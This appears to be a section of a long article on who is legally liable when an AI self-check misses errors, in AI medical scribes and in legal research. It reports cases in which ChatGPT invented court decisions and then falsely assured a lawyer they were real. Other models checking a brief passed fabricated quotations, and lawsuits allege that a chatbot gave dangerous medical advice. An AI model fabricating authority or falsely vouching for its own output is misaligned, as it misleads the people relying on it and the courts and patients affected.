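Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist who misses an abnormality is more likely to be found liable if an AI system flagged it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 participants considered hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When an AI system had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed and 78.7% in a case about cancer. Participants were more lenient if the radiologist had worked without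 AI. They were also more lenient if the AI had missed the abnormality too, or if they learned how often the AI was wrong, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains.

The same group reported a follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53% found a breach, although the radiologist made the same error. A doctor who reads a note both before and after seeing the model's assessment of it might likewise look more careful to a jury, though the second reading takes more time.

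A recorded critique would therefore probably count against a doctor who ignored it, but these experiments can't show by how much. The AI in them read scans that a human was also reading, whereas a self-critique is a model's criticism of its own draft. Jurors might find a sentence naming the missing advice more damning than a flag on a scan. They might also blame the vendor for selling software that detected its own mistake and left it in the note. The participants also only read a scenario, while real jurors hear experts on both sides and then deliberate. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, so the results may matter most to lawyers estimating what a jury would do.

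When a model's self-check passes a faulty output, the situation is closer to the scenario in which the AI also missed the abnormality. Mock jurors were more lenient toward the doctor in that scenario than when the AI had flagged the abnormality, but that comparison doesn't show that a doctor is better off with a passed check than with no check.

The finding on error rates could matter a lot for self-checks, because most of their flags may be false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 notes, about 61 of the 68 that the fact-listing prompt flagged would be safe. A doctor who ignored a flag could fairly tell the jury that about nine in ten flags were wrong, but only if someone had measured the rate. The patient's lawyer would reply that this flag named a fact the doctor could have checked in seconds.

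Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that such biases push radiologists to agree with AI, because a doctor who disagrees and is wrong will have the disagreement used against her. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. The equivalent with an AI scribe would be accepting every suggested addition, which is safer for the doctor but makes the note longer and the emergency instruction harder to find.

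### The hospital

If the doctor is an employee, the hospital is generally liable for her malpractice even if it did nothing wrong itself. Many American doctors are independent contractors, and a patient harmed by one may have to show that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a hospital owes patients duties of its own, including to take reasonable care over its equipment and to adopt adequate rules to ensure the quality of care. The patient must show that the hospital knew or should have known of the failing. Not every state recognises this kind of claim.

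A self-check gives the patient more hospital decisions to challenge, because someone at the hospital approved the product, decided what a pass would mean and set the time for reviewing each note. If a pass let the note skip review altogether, the hospital can't point to a doctor's judgment, and its own policy becomes the main issue. If the hospital required a doctor's signature but allowed two minutes per note, the jury may ask whether it expected the doctor to find omissions. The patient's lawyer could ask for any test results the vendor supplied, since a hospital that had read them would struggle to deny knowing about the self-check's weakness.

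A hospital could also use the check to defend itself. If it tested the software on its own notes, found that the check caught wrong doses but not omissions, and told its doctors to look for omissions themselves, it would have good evidence of reasonable care.

### The vendor and its contract

Vendors usually argue that they sell a tool and that doctors make the decisions. The Alabama Supreme Court considered this argument in 2023 in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (SC-2022-0847), a case about heart-screening software. FindLaw reproduces the opinion.

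Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015, after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic licensed its screening programme from a Texas company, HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests on each patient and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose staff entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. No doctor at the company reviewed the resulting report. Sampson's report listed the ultrasound measurements of his heart as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an arrhythmia caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition.

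Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on the negligence claim against HeartWise. Under the licence, the clinic kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so the doctors were responsible for interpreting the results and diagnosing Sampson. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols, the rules that sorted results into normal and abnormal. The widow had not alleged that it failed at either, and had no evidence that it did.

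She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint and her experts had not testified to it. Her own cardiologist criticised the clinic, not HeartWise, for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties. The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama regulates through a malpractice statute that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise.

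A widow's claim against HeartWise failed because she had blamed the company for the doctors' work and had not proved any fault in its own work. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) attributes the outcome to HeartWise's licence, which left final medical decisions to doctors. That clause mattered, but the opinion leaves more room for claims against vendors than this summary suggests. The court agreed that a material mistake in the company's report could foreseeably injure a patient.

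The chest-pain patient should therefore focus on what the vendor did. It sold a completeness check whose rubric had no item for follow-up instructions, which is more like an inaccurate protocol than a missed diagnosis. He would need an expert to testify that a careful company would have included one. The vendor's contract with the hospital could even help him. The widow cited an earlier Alabama case about a child electrocuted at a hotel vending machine. Under that case, a company that takes on a duty by contract can also owe it to people outside the contract whom a breach would foreseeably injure. If the vendor promised the hospital to check notes for completeness, the patient could argue that the vendor owed him a careful check.

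The Alabama court also revived the fraud claim against HeartWise. A jury could find that Sampson chose the clinic partly because of the company's website, but the court did not decide whether the website's claims were false. A fraud claim is less promising for the chest-pain patient, who never saw the vendor's advertising. The hospital did see it and might have its own claim if the vendor sold the tick as proof that a note was complete.

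The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also went back to the trial court, but only because these defendants had never asked for judgment on them. The decision does not establish that the doctors were negligent, and courts outside Alabama don't have to follow it.

### Product liability in the United States

Sampson's widow did not bring a product liability claim against HeartWise. In such a claim, a patient can argue that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Many states expect a patient who alleges a design defect to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

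The chest-pain patient could propose a check that first lists the facts from the conversation, which cost Fox and colleagues about five cents a note. The vendor would answer that this check missed most of the omissions in their tests, so it would probably have missed this one. But it caught about three in five of the omissions graded critical, and leaving out an instruction to seek emergency care would surely count as critical. If a court accepts that the tests resemble the patient's case, those figures make it slightly more likely than not that the check would have caught the omission.

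The vendor might also say that it told doctors to review every note. For drugs and medical devices, American courts often hold that a proper warning to the doctor satisfies the duty to warn the patient. It is unclear whether they would extend this rule to AI scribes, and a green tick labelled "complete" would undermine the warning.

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. If a patient sued over a clinical note written by an AI scribe, the vendor could argue that the note is just information, and the patient would reply that the suit concerns the design of the software's self-check.

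### The model's developer

If the vendor built its scribe on another company's model, that model's developer is probably the hardest of the four to sue successfully. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law, treats the maker of a component as liable if the component itself is defective. The maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this caused the product's defect. A poor rubric from the vendor doesn't obviously make the model defective if the model could have applied a better one.

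The patient could argue that the developer's training made the model prone both to omit emergency instructions and to overlook their absence. This would be very hard to prove for a single note. Even if omissions rose from 4% to 6% of notes after a change to the reward signal, as in the earlier example, he could not show that the change probably caused the omission in his note. He would have a stronger argument that the defect is a check that passes notes without emergency instructions, because his note is an example of that defect whatever caused the omission.

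Two lawsuits filed in 2026 may show how courts treat a developer whose model gives medical advice directly to the public. In one, Scott Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and the company responds that its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

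CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) describes the other suit, in which David Rosenthal blames ChatGPT's advice on drugs and doses for a mental health crisis that put him in hospital. His lawyers allege a defective design and a failure to warn, though they acknowledge in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on that suit.

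These claims are unproven, and they concern a consumer chatbot, where OpenAI made both the model and the product and no clinician reviewed the answers. Even if both men won, a developer that only supplied a model to a scribe vendor could argue that its case was different.

### The doctors' campaign for a shield

Doctors' organisations want the law to move liability away from the person who signs. In early November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the system is outside their control. This is close to Elish's objection to moral crumple zones.

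The following week the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Where an organisation requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organisation or the vendor responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, whose inputs the physician may be unable to verify.

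Most disputes about a self-checked note would depend on the meaning of "as intended". If the vendor's instructions told doctors to compare every note with the visit, a doctor who relied on the self-check instead would not have legal protection. She would have a strong case for protection if the instructions presented the check as a substitute for that comparison. Lawmakers would have to decide how much a vendor's instructions count when a hospital's schedule makes them impossible to follow.

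Shielding doctors from liability could also leave an injured patient unable to recover damages from anyone. If the doctor is immune and the vendor defeats the negligence claim, as HeartWise did, compulsory insurance doesn't help the patient, because an insurer pays only when the vendor is liable. The AMA's proposal protects patients only if lawmakers also make it easier to hold vendors or hospitals liable.

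The responses Bettelheim reports are mostly about who should monitor AI and don't directly address who should pay. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals find it hard to spot flaws in systems they can't see into. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Bettelheim includes no reply from the companies that sell AI scribes.

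### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A scribe already on the market stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified, for example by a software update or continued learning. The directive doesn't apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European rules.

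The EU's new product liability rules expressly treat software as a product, but not information. Their explanatory recitals include software used over the cloud and class AI providers as manufacturers. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A vendor might compare a clinical note to that newspaper. The comparison looks weak because the patient's complaint is about how the software worked, but the courts will have to decide.

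A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, as with the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, the court takes into account any failure to do so. A vendor that sells a separate safety checker for clinical notes would struggle to argue that this rule doesn't apply to its product. A vendor that sells a scribe with a built-in check could argue that the product's purpose is to write notes.

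Warnings don't make a defective product safe under these rules, and the manufacturer must allow for foreseeable lapses in users' concentration. Telling doctors to review every note would be a poor defence if the vendor could foresee that they would trust the tick. Under Article 13, the doctor's failure to catch the omission does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the patient's own fault can. The vendor would probably argue that the patient was at fault for not following advice he had heard.

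The directive also prevents a contract from limiting the manufacturer's liability to the patient. HeartWise's licence set out who was responsible for which tasks rather than excluding liability, and the Alabama court used it to decide what HeartWise had a duty to do. A similar clause would matter much less under the directive, because the vendor's liability depends on the safety of the product and not on a duty the vendor took on.

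The model's developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the scribe defective. The patient could then recover the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost. If a company is outside the EU, the patient can claim against its importer or authorised representative. A hospital that only uses the scribe is not a manufacturer, but it could become one by substantially modifying the software outside the vendor's control and putting the result into service. Rewriting the check's rubric might count as a substantial modification if it created a new risk, but probably not if the vendor had given hospitals a tool for editing the rubric.

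### Defences and excluded losses

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for professional purposes, and damage to data that has no professional use at all. A patient with lasting heart damage is covered. The directive does not cover financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a client whose lawyer filed a misleading brief would need another kind of claim.

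A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This defence fails if software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, caused the defect, so a vendor that replaced the judge model would remain liable for any defect that resulted. The model's developer has a separate defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, such as a rubric with no item for follow-up advice.

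The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, not just what the company knew. The defence is therefore difficult to use for a self-check that misses omissions, because researchers have already described the problem and published a method for measuring it. It may be more useful for a subtle fault that appears only after reward training.

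### What if the company refuses to disclose its records?

A patient can seldom prove from the outside what is wrong with a scribe. Under Article 9, he can ask the court to order disclosure once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that claimants in many EU countries have never had access to such evidence. The recording, the incomplete note and the passed check should be enough to make his claim plausible. He might then ask for the rubric, the results of any tests on omissions, and records of what the developer rewarded in training.

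The table shows how the vendor might respond, and what would follow under Articles 9 and 10.

| The vendor's response | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| It discloses the rubric, which has no item for follow-up instructions | The patient has strong evidence of a defect |
| It refuses to disclose test results that the court has ordered it to produce | The court presumes that the product is defective |
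| It says that the reward records are trade secrets | The court weighs this, and can restrict who sees the records or order redacted copies |
| It says that it never kept the records | It has nothing to disclose, but the court can presume a defect if the product lacked logging that safety law required |
| It says that the model's developer holds the reward records | The patient must sue the developer too, or use national rules on evidence from third parties |

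The vendor gains little by hiding a bad test result. Suppose its tests showed that its check caught 8% of notes with an omission, about the rate that Fox and colleagues measured for an ordinary judge. Disclosing that result would give the patient good evidence of a defect. If the vendor refused to disclose it, the court would presume a defect, and the vendor would have to prove that the product was safe without relying on its own tests.

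A refusal leads the court to presume a defect, but not causation. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if that kind of defect typically causes such an injury. Delayed treatment after a missing emergency instruction seems to fit. The vendor can rebut this presumption too, for instance by showing that the on-call doctor never opened the note.

If disclosure doesn't settle the matter and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the patient, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows that whatever it presumes is likely. He does not have to explain how the AI system works. This could help him against a developer whose reward records are complete but impossible to interpret.

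Courts can order disclosure only of evidence that is necessary and proportionate, so a request for every training score would probably fail. A patient would do better to ask for the reward's criteria and their weights, and for omission rates before and after training. The court can require the company to present this evidence in an understandable form, and under the recitals, disclosure also covers documents that the company has to compile. But the directive leaves national law to determine how specific a request must be.

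### Claims against European doctors and hospitals

The directive leaves claims against the doctor and the hospital to national law, under which the patient usually has to prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make these claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume causation in some cases. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the vendor over the check than the hospital for relying on it.

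Each EU country also has to write the product directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. As of June, only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. If a country misses the deadline, patients there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

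The drafts differ in ways that could affect this claim. Sweden's would require the patient to seek disclosure before relying on the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult. Finland's would not, though an earlier request would strengthen his case. Finland also plans not to allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, which Germany and Sweden propose to keep. A vendor could therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, for a fault in its self-check that no test available at the time could have revealed.

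## Who answers for an error in legal work that a model had checked?

The lawyer who signs a court filing answers for its errors, and the lawyers who manage her may too. In the American cases below, checking one AI tool's work with another did not excuse anyone. A client who loses money usually has to claim against the lawyer, because the company that sold the tool is well protected against claims.

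### Asking ChatGPT whether its own cases were real

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca in New York over a knee injury, submitted a filing that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented, among them *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that the cases were real and could be found in Westlaw, LexisNexis and the Federal Reporter, according to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023).

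Schwartz gave two accounts under oath of his questions to the chatbot. In May 2023 he presented its answers as an assurance that had misled him, which is how people often retell the story. In June he said he had asked only after the court ordered his colleague to explain the citations, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. By then the lawyers had cited the cases and given the court what they claimed were copies. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith.

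Schwartz also looked for the full text of *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but told himself that it might be unpublished or hard to access. The failed search was good evidence that the case didn't exist, while ChatGPT's answer was hardly evidence at all, because the same system had made the case up.

The lawyer who signed the response, Peter LoDuca, had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done when Avianca first questioned the cases.

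### One AI tool checking another

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a leasing agent appealed after losing a claim about her pay and the end of her job. The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in her opening brief were fabricated (the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion). Her lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors, according to *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025) by James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court.

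Mixon concludes that the tools amplified each other's fabrications. That may be right, but we would need a record of what the lawyer asked each tool, and what it returned, to know whether the tools did this or simply missed the errors. Either way, checks by models from three other developers did not keep the false quotations out of the brief.

The lawyer argued that he hadn't known AI could invent legal authority. The Texas prosecutors' association TDCAA (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument because lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the cases they cite, whatever tool supplied them. The court fined him $10,000. But it refused to award legal fees to the other side, partly because they hadn't reported the fabrications and seem to have learned of them from the court, according to WisBlawg (2025), a University of Wisconsin blog.

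In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a New York trademark case, a lawyer told Judge Katherine Polk Failla that he had put his brief through vLex, then through a citation checker called Paxton AI, then through AI once more. Fourteen of the brief's 60 cited cases did not exist. He suggested that the checks had introduced the errors.

Failla found the lawyer's account incoherent and concluded that AI had invented the cases and that he had never verified them. *Flycatcher* is poor evidence of how well three rounds of AI review work, since it isn't clear what they consisted of, but it is much better evidence of whether such a review can serve as a defence. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that Failla held that even if she fully believed the lawyer, he would have broken the rules by filing cases he hadn't read.

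He filed false citations twice more while the court was looking into the first set. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the fake cases.

### Why the check hasn't been an excuse

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York held that this inquiry requires, at a minimum, reading the authorities. A lawyer can have a model search for cases or criticise a draft, but she must still read the cases herself. The duty is also personal. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And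 You're Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which one brief still contained a chatbot's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The court penalised the lawyer partly because he let other people use his login to file papers he hadn't written or reviewed.

A lawyer's honest belief in the model's check could still affect the penalty. When a federal judge in New York raises sanctions on her own initiative, she must find subjective bad faith, meaning the lawyer knew of the falsehood or deliberately avoided learning of it. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. If the opposing party asks for sanctions, unreasonable conduct is enough, but the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

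Mata's lawyers cited an earlier case in which a junior lawyer escaped sanctions after signing a false complaint. He had relied on the client's sworn statement and on his firm's partners, and nothing suggested that he had reason to doubt them. A lawyer who trusted a "citation confirmed" mark might try the same argument, but it is less convincing now than it would have been in 2022 because, after years of publicity, few lawyers can claim to have had no reason for doubt. In *Flycatcher*, the judge found that counsel at least knew there was a high probability of false citations.

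Courts seem to give more weight to how a lawyer responds when someone questions a citation than to what she did to check it. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes a similar remark from *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), in which another appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

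### Duties of lawyers and their managers

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI (GAI). The opinion does not bind courts, and each state sets its own rules, but it is the usual reference point. Under the opinion, a competent lawyer should reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, and should verify its output. How much verification is needed depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill.

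This allows a lawyer to rely on a tool that someone has tested. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before filing, the lawyer must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority.

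Managers must also set clear policies on how the firm may use AI, and supervisors must make sure the people under them follow the professional rules. A partner who told her associates to stop checking once they saw "citation confirmed" could therefore breach her own duty even though she signed nothing.

The leading English case is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the Divisional Court considered two sets of false citations together. In one, a trainee barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor filed legal research that his own client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even when someone else did the research. It compared this duty to that of a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. Neither lawyer claimed to have been reassured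 by a model's check, but such a check would probably not excuse a lawyer any more than a trainee's assurance would.

The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct could have justified contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. It also said that written guidance was not enough on its own, and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make people follow it. In future cases the court will ask whether they have.

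In October 2026, Vaquill still recommended Opinion 512 to law firms as the standard, but several American states are adding rules. The State Bar of California took comments until May 2026 on proposed amendments to the state's professional rules, and it also lists a bill on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. One state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That wording covers invented cases more clearly than real cases that are misdescribed.

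### How many cases, and what penalties?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill, 2,184 by 10 October, of which 1,492 were American.

The 2,184 cases include 885 American ones in which the people responsible were representing themselves. Lawyers appear in 587 of the American cases, and the annual number of those rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. By Vaquill's count, about one in five of the 587 led to a professional sanction. Some entries record only a warning. The figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

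Among cases involving lawyers that have a dollar figure, the median is $3,000 and the highest is $110,204.38, but these figures combine fines with the other side's legal costs. Mondaq reports that in *People v. Alvarez* (2025), a California court fined a defence lawyer $1,500 for citing one nonexistent case and misdescribing two others. Other penalties aren't financial. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, and Colorado suspended a lawyer in 2023 after he falsely blamed an intern.

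### Four kinds of error

Software can detect some legal errors with near certainty, but finding others takes someone who understands the law. The table separates four kinds of error, with examples mostly from *Noland*.

| Error | Example | What a database lookup can settle | What needs legal judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority doesn't exist | *Varghese*, in *Mata* | Whether a case with that name, citation, court and date is in the database | Whether a near match is the case the writer meant |
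| The quotation is false | "Frivolous litigation tactics", attributed to *Heckert v. MacDonald* | Whether those words appear in the opinion | Whether cuts or missing context change the meaning |
| The holding is misdescribed | *Peake v. Underwood*, cited on repeated motions, which it does not address | Whether the case is real and whether a later court overruled it | What the court decided, and whether that supports the sentence |
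| Contrary authority is missing | A brief that omits *Le Francois v. Goel*, described below | Little, though a search can suggest candidates | Whether a case is binding and goes against the argument |

Even the check in the first row can miss an error. The *Flycatcher* lawyer defended one false citation with a screenshot of a search result for a case with almost the same name. That case was real, but it had a different citation and concerned credit reporting, not the New York consumer law he was arguing about. A checker that accepts similar names would have passed the false citation.

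Exact text matching works well for checking quotations. The same lawyer attributed to *Mata* a sentence from a law firm's article about the case, and a search of the opinion would have shown that the sentence wasn't there. But a quotation can mislead even when its words are genuine. Castel mentions a lawyer who used ellipses so freely that he misrepresented what a court had held.

The late-claim brief has the third kind of error. It would pass every lookup in the table because the case is real, no court has overruled it, and the brief can quote it accurately. A model that compares the brief with the opinion may well detect the error, but its conclusion is a legal interpretation that someone has to check.

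The leasing agent in *Noland* argued that the trial judge had no power to consider a second motion for summary judgment (a request to decide a case without a trial) that raised nothing new. California's Supreme Court had held the opposite in *Le Francois* in 2005. If a brief left that decision out, a tool that verified every citation in the brief would miss it. This omission resembles the missing chest-pain instruction but is harder to fix, because the law that might bear on an argument, unlike the facts in a conversation with a patient, is not a finite list.

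American lawyers must tell the court about binding authority they know directly contradicts their client's position if the other side hasn't cited it. A lawyer who never found *Le Francois* doesn't break that rule, though she may have failed in her duty of competence.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) includes an analysis of 3,609 errors, which classifies 53% as nonexistent cases, 20% as false quotations and 26% as misdescribed cases. This suggests that a lookup could have caught the first two kinds, which make up nearly three-quarters of the errors. But the analysis covers only errors that courts noticed, and a nonexistent case is much easier to notice than a slightly exaggerated holding. It also has no category for missing contrary authority. The real share of errors that take legal judgment to catch is therefore probably higher.

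Searching a legal database won't catch every fabrication. ChatGPT made up police testimony that a lawyer used in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Catching that error would have required checking the trial record.

### How often are legal research tools wrong?

The best-known figures come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale reported their 2024 tests of products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software finds relevant documents and a model then writes an answer from them. According to UNC Law Library, they still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions.

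The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support what it said, so its figures include the third kind of error. It also used deliberately hard questions, some with a false premise, so its results don't show that a third of ordinary answers were wrong. The products have also changed a great deal since.

A newer test gives better results. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI put about 200 American legal research questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. The four products' overall scores, which combined accuracy with the quality of sources and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Subtracting these scores from 100 doesn't give figures comparable to the Stanford rates, because the questions and the marking were different. The test left out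 the two largest vendors.

Neither study measured whether a model notices the mistakes in its own legal research, which a firm would need to know before relying on a self-check. Neither study covers the version of CoCounsel Legal that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. Court records show that specialist tools can also make errors. By Vaquill's count, between 30 and 40 of the American cases involving lawyers name a product sold to the legal profession. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

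### Why vendors seldom pay

In their standard contracts, vendors typically tell the law firm to verify everything, don't promise accuracy, and limit what the firm can recover, often to the fees it has paid. Suppose a firm pays $6,000 a year for a tool, and a client loses a $500,000 claim because of an error in a brief that passed the tool's check. Under a cap of one year's fees, the firm could recover at most $6,000 from the vendor, even if it proved a breach of contract.

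The client has no contract with the vendor, so any claim against it would have to be in negligence or product liability. A bad brief usually costs the client money without causing injury or property damage. Courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant had a special relationship with the person who suffered it or took on responsibility towards them. Product liability has similar limits, and the EU's new directive excludes purely financial loss.

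The client would therefore naturally sue the lawyer, who owes the client a duty of care and often has insurance. The client doesn't have to prove anything about how the tool works. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumes that the losing client in *Flycatcher* would now have to sue its lawyer for malpractice. A malpractice suit can still fail, because the client normally has to show that competent work would have produced a better result. If the late claim would have failed anyway, the misdescribed precedent did the client little harm.

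A vendor is easier to sue if it overstated what its tool could do. A firm that bought a tool because of a specific false claim about its accuracy might sue for misrepresentation, and English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms. Some lawyers also want to extend product liability. The State Bar of California's reading list includes an article in which Eran Kahana (2026) argues that a lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI is a product liability case. But as long as the signing lawyer remains responsible for checking the work, a vendor can argue that her failure to check it caused the loss.

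### When the court makes the error

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case in New Jersey included false quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases. Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi, which blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

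A court can also adopt a lawyer's false citation. In a California custody dispute over a dog called Kyra, one side's lawyer relied on two cases that did not exist as cited. One came from an article on Reddit. The other side's lawyer did not notice, and when the court asked him to write up its ruling against his client, he included both cases. The court approved the document. On appeal, the first lawyer cited the cases again and later explained that she had assumed citations in the court's record "had already been vetted".

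The lawyer took a repetition of her own side's error as independent confirmation of it, which is much like a model approving its own draft. The appeal court in *Campos & Munoz* (2026) fined her $5,000. It agreed that the lower court had erred by relying on fictitious cases but left the order in place, because the man who wanted to see the dog had given up the objection when his own lawyer drafted the order without raising the problem.

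As that case shows, correcting a court's error depends largely on the parties, who must notice it in time to ask the judge to fix the order or to appeal. Under California's judicial standards, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify the output. The appeal court later added a note to its opinion saying that it is equally important for judges to verify the citations in lawyers' draft orders.

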